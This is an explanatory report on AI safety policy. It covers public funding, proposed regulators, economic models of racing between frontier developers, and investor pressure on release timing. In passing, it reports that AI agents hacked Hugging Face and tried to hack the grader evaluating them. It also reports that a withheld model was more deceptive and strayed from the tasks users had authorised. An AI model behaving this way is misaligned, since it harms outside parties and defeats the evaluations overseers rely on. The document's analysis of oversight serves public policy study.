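# Government Policy for AI Safety: Public Funding, New Regulators and the Pressure to Release

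## What can governments do about AI safety?

Governments can try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm by funding work to make it safer, regulating the companies that build it, or both. The harms people worry about range from cyberattacks and fraud to AI systems that escape human control. A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable systems, and they compete for customers, investors and researchers.

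A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Training and running them takes very large numbers of specialised chips, whose work is called "compute". *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Capability research makes models able to do more. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm, or makes their dangers easier to measure. A chip doing one of these jobs cannot do another at the same time, which is why many policy proposals concern who gets the compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI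 Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers only one company in one week, and it depends on what the company counts as safety.

It is hard to decide which work counts as capability research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) looked for a definition that would hold up under a legal limit on such research, when every developer would have a reason to relabel its work. They would rather classify a harmless activity as capability research than miss a real case. The safest definition by that standard covers everything an AI company does, but they reject it, partly because it would leave the company no spare compute for safety. Commercial work can also improve safety unintentionally. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) point out that companies competing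 to sell coding assistants may make their models easier to control because customers want that.

Release pressure means the financial and competitive reasons a developer has to deploy a model sooner than its own safety judgement would favour. For example, a company is under release pressure if its testers want another month with a model but a rival has just launched something better. A company that sincerely but wrongly believes its model is safe has a different problem, which relieving commercial pressure would do little to fix.

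### Development, internal use and release

A government could try to slow AI development, internal use or public release, which public debate tends to conflate. The speed of development is how quickly a company's best models become more capable. Internal use is what staff and AI agents do with a model inside the company, including building its successor. Public release is when customers get access.

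A policy can slow AI development while barely affecting which products customers can use, or vice versa. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates a slowdown in which capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. Development would slow sharply, but customers could keep using the company's products. Requiring government approval before each model's release would delay the product, but unless the rule also covered internal use, the developer could still use the unreleased model to write code and run experiments. Such use is already substantial. EconoTimes reports Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven research took up about 12% of its research and development compute in one July week.

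Pacing means deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt "common limits" on capability and cross each one only after they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One measure he suggested was pretraining loss, a score for how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea of a shared measure but had reservations about this one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but describes three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One drawback is that the score does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a company could presumably make a good deal of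 progress there without changing the score.

### Why markets may supply too little safety

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI built or supervised those agents. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) lists the incident among the year's security breaches. Bryan and Teodoridis argue that if developers do not pay for such damage, they will race to market regardless of the risk, because the first to release gains an advantage while others bear much of the loss.

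Innovation also has positive externalities. Early inventors make later breakthroughs possible but do not collect the profit from them, so markets tend to produce too little research as well as too much danger. Bryan and Teodoridis conclude that a regulator has to encourage innovation while discouraging its harmful forms, usually without knowing which forms are harmful. Liability that is too strict would reduce the danger but worsen the shortage of research.

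A public good is something that many can use at once and that is hard to charge for, so markets supply too little of it. A published method for detecting when a model is lying is one example. Every developer can use it, including rivals that paid nothing towards it, so each company would prefer that somebody else did the work. This is the standard argument for public research funding, and Bryan and Teodoridis partly accept it, listing safety among the things that may be easier to encourage outside private companies. They add that academics have their own incentives, such as those set by journals and grant committees, which can narrow what they study. Some safety research is not a public good, because a company that makes its own product more reliable can charge for the improvement and keep the technique secret.

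Information asymmetry here means that a developer knows more about its model than buyers or officials do. In a recent example, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, received unusual access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions in full, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic itself argues in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public needs more information, and offers figures on how much research AI performs, how well staff can oversee AI agents and where compute goes.

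Some things are unknown to AI companies as well as governments, though. METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. Disclosure rules can give governments information that companies already have, but someone has to fund research to learn what nobody yet knows.

### The instruments

The table marks whether each instrument spends public money, constrains companies or does both. It leaves out the ordinary cost of enforcing a law.

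| Instrument | How it works | Spends or constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | The state pays universities, non-profits or companies to do safety research. | Spends |
| Government testing institutes | Public employees test frontier models and develop better tests. | Spends |
| Free computing power | The state gives safety researchers chip time they could not afford. | Spends |
| Prizes | The state pays whoever solves a stated safety problem. | Spends |
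| Purchasing | Agencies buy AI only from developers that meet safety conditions. | Both |
| Subsidies and ownership stakes | The state lowers a developer's costs or buys shares, and attaches conditions or uses its votes. | Both |
| Taxes and levies | Developers pay according to their revenue, compute or risk. | Constrains, and raises money |
| Disclosure rules | Developers must report test results, safety plans and incidents. | Constrains |
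| Audits | Outside examiners check a developer's practices and claims. | Constrains |
| Pre-release approval | A developer needs official permission before it deploys a model. | Both |
| Limits on pace | The law caps capability, or the compute that goes into raising it, until safety work reaches a milestone. | Constrains |
| Liability | Courts make a developer pay for harm that its model causes. | Constrains |

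Several of these marks depend on a policy's details. A subsidy without conditions is only spending. Pre-release approval counts as both spending and constraint because officials must examine each model themselves, and people who can do that are expensive to hire. A testing institute starts to constrain companies only when the law requires them to hand over their models instead of letting them volunteer. The main examples of such institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A law firm alert, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), lists CAISI under a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

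Governments can also combine several safety measures in one law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would create a single national framework for disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

### Who wants what

The Trump administration has come closest to funding safety work without regulating. It maintains a federal testing body, opposes any slowdown, and in September 2026 accepted voluntary commitments from AI and chip companies (the White House accord) instead of new federal rules. The best argument for this approach is that research adds to shared knowledge about safety, while an early rule can lock in a bad version of a technology. Bryan and Teodoridis, who do not reject regulation, illustrate this risk with nuclear power. By 1962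 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and the industry settled on light-water reactors, which experts even then did not consider the most promising design for efficiency or safety.

Others would regulate through existing laws and agencies. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance specialist and former Walmart lawyer, expects restraints aimed at particular harms, through product liability and tighter export controls, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Existing regulators can act sooner because they don't have to wait for Congress to create a new agency. They also know their fields already, as a medical regulator knows what can go wrong in a hospital.

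The case for a new regulator is that none of those agencies is responsible for general-purpose models as such, and few employ people who could tell whether a developer's safety claims are true. A specialised body with the power to demand information would address this gap in knowledge between developers and government. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed one in 2023, with authority to license developers. Senator Elissa Slotkin, who also compares AI with nuclear technology, is asking for a more modest step, a joint committee of Congress to oversee AI. Representative Thomas Massie doubts that such oversight would stay honest. Newsweek reports that he believes technology executives write the laws that govern them and finance the politicians who pass them. Economists call this danger regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

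Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for strong regulation to slow frontier AI development in democracies and, as Gan summarises him, for spending the time gained on safety research. On this view, the extra time is wasted without the research, and the research may never catch up if development keeps accelerating. This approach need not require a larger public budget. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require developers to reserve a minimum share of their own compute for safety, so the companies and their customers would pay for it.

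Others would rely more on markets and courts. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) places the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in a camp that believes regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China. They do want a single federal statute to override the states' rules. According to Bryan and Teodoridis, economic theory supports liability after the fact considerably more than bans in advance, because nobody can foresee which line of research will turn out well. They would reserve advance restrictions for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. But a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount the company could pay, and the damage from the worst outcomes people fear from AI would far exceed that.

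Some positions fall outside this list. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Gage also describes a populist camp whose concern is who controls the technology. Some industry money supports regulation. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for binding rules on frontier developers, including Anthropic.

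### Why the question became urgent in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 large majorities of Americans wanted tighter control of AI, and an election had changed who could act on that. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of adults would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if development slowed, and that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Offered four options on pace, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. In an Associated Press survey the following month, described by Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64% thought AI was moving too fast and 8% too slow. These questions did not ask what people would give up for a delay. In the Quinnipiac survey, 69% also valued staying ahead of China, and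 Claims Journal notes that the survey leaves unclear which of the two goals people would put first. In the November midterms, Democrats won both houses of Congress, with 256 House seats to 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44 by WilmerHale's count. How much AI contributed to this result is debatable. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combines views on AI with local anger over buildings and electricity bills. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judges that AI decided few races beyond some local contests and ballot measures. He still expects the new Congress to pass a law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models within months of convening in January 2027, though the law would need President Trump's signature.

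## Why might competing companies move faster than is safe?

Several AI executives have said they would like to go slower. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said it would be very hard to reach an enforceable agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange. In September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Commercial incentives may explain why companies that all want to slow down don't do so. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns of a race to the bottom driven by these incentives, and economists have tried to work out how such a race operates.

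*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and a team can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety. If nobody knows how capable any team is, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e is how much each team hates losing to another, and μ is how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. When μ and e are 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Lowering e to 0.5 reduces the chance with two teams to zero.

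### How speed adds to the danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast developers choose to move, rather than which precautions they choose to take. Three developers each divide their compute among serving customers (45% in the baseline), capability research (50%) and safety research (5%). The safety share stays fixed, so a developer that slows down moves chips from capability research to serving customers.

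The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months at the baseline speed. Better AI speeds up research, so the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only 3. Gan places three quarters of the total danger in those last 3 months.

Halving the share of compute that a developer uses for research, from 50% to 25%, lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22. Compute doubles every six months however the developer uses it, so a slower developer has more chips when it reaches each later stage.

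The danger is that an AI system causes a catastrophe or escapes human control. Gan measures it as a hazard, the rate per month at which the catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already. Monthly hazards add up, so a hazard of 1% a month for a year makes a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which means a probability of about 11%. Part of the hazard comes from having a powerful model in use and accumulates every month. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both parts. In the baseline, a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been.

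A developer that slows down knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level, exposed to whatever danger remains. The "value of a month", or V, is the net amount by which one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard. At the baseline speed, the extra knowledge lowers cumulative hazard by about 10.8% a month and the extra exposure raises it by about 2.6%, so V is a little over 8%. Because V measures cumulative hazard, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 73%, not to 67%. V shrinks as developers slow down, because safety researchers have already had years to learn and another month adds little.

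### When a company stops speeding up

Each of the three developers in the model has a business to protect and a chance at commercial leadership, a prize only one of them can win. A catastrophe at any developer destroys all three businesses and the prize. Finishing early improves a developer's odds. A developer one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level.

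According to Gan, a developer keeps adding speed until

V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

V is the value of a month, and N is the number of developers, here 3. The discount rate, r, is the share of its money's value a developer loses by waiting a month for it, here 0.25%. κ (kappa) is how strongly each month of head start improves the odds of winning, here 0.075. π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, here one half. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces hazard by at least the amount on the right-hand side.

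The formula comes from one developer's private calculation. Finishing a month sooner is worth 0.25% to it because the money arrives earlier, and another 2.5% because its odds of the prize improve. Its models account for a third of the industry's danger, so the lost month adds a third of V to the hazard. That extra hazard threatens all three businesses, but the developer counts only the threat to its own. It speeds up until a third of V equals 2.75%, so V is about 8.3%.

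The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of this 8.3%. The danger to rivals that the developer ignores (the hazard externality) accounts for 0.50 points, and discounting accounts for 0.25.

A common rule is a limit that applies equally to all competing developers. If all three finish a month later, no developer's chance of winning the prize changes, and whoever sets the limit considers the danger to all three businesses. Discounting is then the only remaining reason to move faster, so the hurdle drops to 0.25% a month. The table gives the results.

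| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
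| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in the table maximises the developers' joint profits, so in this scenario the companies would gain from slowing almost to a halt even if they cared about nobody else. Counting the harm to the public would strengthen the case for delay, while counting what customers lose by waiting for better models would weaken it.

The 69-month figure is only a rough guide. With 0.06% of compute, capability research nearly stops, and it finishes only because compute keeps doubling every six months. After 69 months there would be nearly 3,000 times as much compute as at the start, and it isn't obvious that anyone would pay for so many chips while models barely improved. A rule that adds at most a year is easier to imagine as a law, but it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

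More competitors raise the hurdle, from 5.0% with two developers to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, whom Gan cites, also find that splitting up the industry shifts resources towards speed. Gan's result assumes that the number of developers doesn't affect the industry's total danger at a given speed. If each new developer adds danger, individual developers may slow down as the number of rivals grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

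### Why one company's restraint achieves little

If only one of the three developers adopts the common rule's research share, Gan finds that its rivals slow down from 50% to 35% and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. The same limit on all three would reduce the probability to 6%, so one company's restraint achieves only about 27% of the gain. Most of that comes from removing the restrained developer's own share of the danger, since the model's formula would put the risk at about 61% even if the rivals did not slow down. The rivals account for two thirds of the danger, and a catastrophe at either of them destroys the careful company too.

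A promise by all three would not hold either, because each would gain by breaking it. At the common rule's speed, another month of delay is worth only 0.25%, far below the 8.3% each developer requires when acting alone. Gan expects the White House accord not to slow the race, because it commits companies to controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. When Gan tried raising every developer's safety share, the developers offset part of the benefit by racing harder.

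In the model, open publication would slow developers as much as a common rule does. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so there would be no contest. The hazard externality would also disappear, because one developer's extra research would bring everyone's finish forward by a third as much as if all three had done it, and would add a third as much hazard. Each developer would then face the same trade-off as the industry as a whole, and its hurdle would drop to 0.25%.

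In practice, openness falls short of this. Gan points out that a delay before publication restores some of the head start, that companies may keep their best findings private, and that rivals abroad can read whatever is published. The model also covers only the risk of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. It leaves out the risk that criminals will use published methods, which might be a good reason not to publish.

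### How much depends on the assumptions

The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies are scenario assumptions, not estimates. They come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of tentative policy proposals. The group offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would go and how hard it would be to make AI safe. It also guessed that strict regulation could reduce the risk to about 40%, and Gan used that guess to set the assumed productivity of safety research.

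Gan also assumed that racing developers put 50% of their compute into capability research, and then chose κ to produce that result. Discounting and the externality explain 0.75% of the hurdle, and the 7.5% attributed to the contest is whatever was left over, so it doesn't measure how fiercely companies compete. If the danger really is this great and companies race this fast anyway, something else must be driving them. They may be drawn by the prize, or they may underestimate the danger. The model excludes the second explanation because it assumes that developers know the hazard exactly.

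The contest accounts for less of the gap between racing and the common rule if AI is less dangerous. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the hurdle is 1.7% a month, still about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. Discounting and the externality contribute 0.75 percentage points of that, and the contest contributes about 1 point. A common rule would reduce the risk from 25% to about 4%, a gain of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the 75% scenario. Removing the contest first would close 69% of the gap, compared with 91% in the 75% scenario. These shares depend on the order of removal, because the effects of the contest and the externality multiply each other. If the externality is removed first, the contest accounts for 20% of the gap in the lower-risk scenario and 39% in the higher-risk one. The averages over both orders are 44% and 65%.

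Liability or a tax could in principle make a developer count the danger it creates for others, but the developer would still want to win. In the 75% scenario, Gan calculates that the risk would fall to 33% if developers counted all of the danger from their own research but still competed for the prize. That is a large improvement, but still well above the 6% under the common rule.

The model fails in several situations, in the sense that no value of κ makes racing developers settle at 50%:

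- The takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. The danger then falls in so few months that hurrying through them saves a lot of exposure.
- The probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Discounting and the externality would then push developers past 50% even with no prize to win.
- A 12-month pause for safety research would still leave the risk above about 49%.
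- More than about 79% of the hazard comes from having powerful models in use, as opposed to training new ones.

Surveys of AI researchers report median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, which would be below the 11.8% limit. Gan replies that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. Companies could still race even if the risk were below the limit. At the baseline level of competition, with a takeoff lasting 9 or 12 months, developers would put 95% of their compute into capability research.

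The case for delay also depends on safety research working. If researchers learned nothing from the extra time, each month of delay would only add exposure to risk, and even a rule covering all companies would not slow development.

### Can companies slow down without a rule?

In Gan's model, each developer picks a research share and keeps it. Real companies watch one another and adjust, which might let them slow down together without government intervention. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when this could work.

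Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises steadily but more slowly than the capability of a firm at full speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

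Firms that race always go at full speed, while firms that pace advance together along the safety threshold. If one pacing firm gets ahead, it eventually waits for the other to catch up. Pacing is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by abandoning it while the other keeps pacing.

The result depends on how dangerous a race would be, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the actual risk does. They compare this hazard with two cut-offs, (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α. Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, so 1−g is how much faster a race goes than safe development. α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it.

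Below the lower cut-off, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not, because the extra profit from racing outweighs the danger. Between the cut-offs, both are equilibria. Above the higher cut-off, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing no longer is, since a firm would gain from slowing briefly even if its rival never slowed. The second cut-off is higher because a firm that slows alone gives up its own growth and is still harmed by its rival's.

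One numerical example shows how companies can get stuck racing. With g at one half, α at 2 and β at 1, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Two level firms each get 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace and about 0.34 if both race, so both would rather pace together. But a firm slightly in the lead gets 0.3396 if it slows down against a determined racer and 0.3448 if it races straight away. Slowing loses it only about 1.5%, but this is enough to keep the race going.

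This middle case fits what Hassabis and Amodei said in January, that they would slow down if everyone else did. It is also more hopeful than Gan's result. A promise to pace development can hold here because a firm that breaks it can expect its rival to start racing too. But the firms have to begin early enough. If they are level but already far above the safety threshold, they race, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and exposure.

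Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the danger is greater and firms are more patient. Public funding for safety research might therefore help companies hold back, but it would not be enough by itself. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety progresses almost as fast as a firm at full speed, when risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold.

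### Hidden progress

All this assumes that each firm can see the other's progress immediately. In practice companies have models that outsiders don't know about, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. A firm that breaks the pace can then race for the whole lag before anyone notices. Its rival will start racing when it finds out, but the first firm keeps its lead, which grows with the length of the lag. Pacing fails at any lag if the danger is low, holds at any lag if the danger is high, and at intermediate levels holds only if the lag is short enough.

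In this version, an undeployed model poses no risk, which is doubtful. Amodei writes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to hack the "grader" evaluating them, so they were presumably being tested at the time. Secret development may therefore be dangerous in itself, as well as bad for trust.

Outside evaluators working inside each company could help its rivals learn sooner whether it has gone faster than it said it would. Fudenberg and Koh mention METR as an example. Anthropic committed to giving such evaluators employee-like access, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that they have begun work. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment, but this need not defeat the purpose, because rivals only need prompt information about the company's pace and don't have to see its research.

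More information about rivals can raise or lower the risk. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the risk for two teams rises from 50% to 67% once they know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival has more reason to cut corners. The teams choose only once, so they cannot use this information to reciprocate a rival's restraint or punish its cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart. If news of a stop travels slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes. If it travels faster, each may prefer to wait for the other to stop first. As a result, when trust is moderate, a small gain in transparency can undo an early stop that a larger gain would restore. Together, these results suggest that revealing whether a company is keeping to a limit is more useful than revealing who is ahead.

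### Competition on safety, and agreements

Amodei accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real", but argues that competition can also improve safety through a "Race to the Top". He says that many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that the companies they turned down became much more interested in the practice after a few recruits told them why. He says that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible. It also operates in Bryan and Teodoridis' example, where customers want coding assistants that are easy to control. None of the models above includes employees or customers who reward safety, so we cannot use them to judge how strong the effect is. The models also assume that players calculate perfectly, unlike the people in behavioural experiments on races.

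Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent companies from coordinating a pause. The firms modelled in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* need no formal agreement, because each responds to what it sees the other do. Real companies would find that harder, because they have not yet agreed on a measure of capability and would have to find a common pace without discussing it. In September Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and by November he was proposing that Congress write speed limits into law.

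## Does reliance on investors push companies to release early?

Investors give frontier developers a reason to hurry, but the evidence so far doesn't show that this is the main one. The developers in Gan's model have no investors, yet they race because each wants to win. Real developers also need large sums of outside money, and critics often argue that this need determines when they release their models. Anthropic had to publish its accounts and describe its risks before it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, which made the critics' argument easier to test.

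### From raising money to releasing a model

The argument is that training frontier models takes more money than a young company earns, so the company turns to investors, who expect fast growth. Growth depends on having better models to sell. The company also signs multi-year computing contracts and has to pay for the chips whether or not its next model is ready.

Anthropic's figures support much of this. They come from its Form S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that by early November the company had committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Google's cloud business accounts for $121.3 billion of that. The total equals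 about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Investors paid a price based on high expected growth. The share sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) and valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026), or about 22 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. But growth had already slowed. Rijo's figures imply that revenue rose 144% from the first quarter to the second, and 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to people disliking several of Anthropic's recent models and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra being impressive.

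In September, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from GPT-6 Astra, according to three sources cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Its IPO was approaching, and Amodei had just called for the whole industry to slow down. This episode fits the critics' account better than any other, but the sources described a response to a rival, and a company can bring a launch forward for commercial reasons without cutting its tests.

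Long compute contracts also add pressure to release early. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Without the donation charges, the quarter would have shown a profit. Compute rented at short notice costs much more than compute under multi-year contracts, so a developer can save a great deal by committing early, but it then needs revenue to arrive on schedule.

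Anthropic was not short of cash, though. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion before the listing. If all its growth came from new models, and a six-week delay pushed that growth back by six weeks, revenue would run about 16% below its previous path at the third quarter's growth rate. That is some $2.7 billion in a quarter the size of the third. Anthropic could afford that loss, but it might lose much more if customers moved to a rival during the delay and stayed there. That larger loss would come from competition, and the company would face it even if it never needed another investor.

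OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, so outsiders know less about how badly it needs new money. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, says the company is now expected to list in 2027.

Some investors also supply developers with compute. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and offers it a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. Such an investor can earn money when the developer uses more chips as well as when the developer's shares rise.

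### What a listing and a charter change

A listed company's share price moves every day, and analysts look for anything that might lower it. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards "could ever slow product releases" or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. Investors who follow that advice may sell when the company delays a model for safety.

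A company that lists its shares must also describe its risks to investors, and it is legally liable for what it says. The State of AI, a news site, argues that talk of existential risk used to do Anthropic little harm, because it made the company look like the careful one. In a prospectus, the same talk becomes a legal statement to people deciding whether to buy shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic tells investors that its models increasingly do its safety research, that misaligned behaviour could undermine this work, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

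These warnings inform the public, but they don't oblige Anthropic to reduce the risks, and they give the company some protection if shareholders later sue. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty allows directors to delay a model at shareholders' expense but doesn't specify when they should. Under Delaware law, only stockholders above a minimum holding can sue to enforce this duty, so members of the public who might be harmed cannot.

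Control of the votes probably matters more. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would gain power only if enough founders left. Either way, people who bought shares in November cannot vote out the directors for holding back a model. They can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

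### Hurried and delayed releases

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its models from several months to a few days. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Both accounts could be true, since shorter testing isn't necessarily worse. Judging whether it had become less thorough would require knowing what the testers had wanted to check and couldn't.

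In February 2026, Anthropic loosened a pledge in its 2023 safety policy never to train more capable models unless it could first guarantee adequate safeguards. Memorandum, a newsletter, reports that the company replaced this with a rule that it would pause only if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was material. The first condition lets Anthropic continue as long as a rival is ahead.

Two months later Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, the first model it had publicly judged too dangerous for general release. Fortune (2026) put the company's value at about $380 billion at the time and reported that it was preparing to go public. By November its value had roughly quadrupled. Many things contributed to the increase, but withholding a powerful model evidently didn't deter investors.

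In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI's stock-market listing was still ahead, so companies do not always put impressing investors first. OpenAI was also in a strong competitive position after GPT-6 Astra, which may have made waiting easier. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month OpenAI wrote in "Managing frontier AI risk" that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, though outsiders cannot tell from this how quickly it would have released models without them.

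On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company is moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

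News reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. Johnson describes a later release, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the company moved the start of pre-training, the first stage of training, from November to January. Of these delays, only the later start to training would slow development, and customers might not notice it for months.

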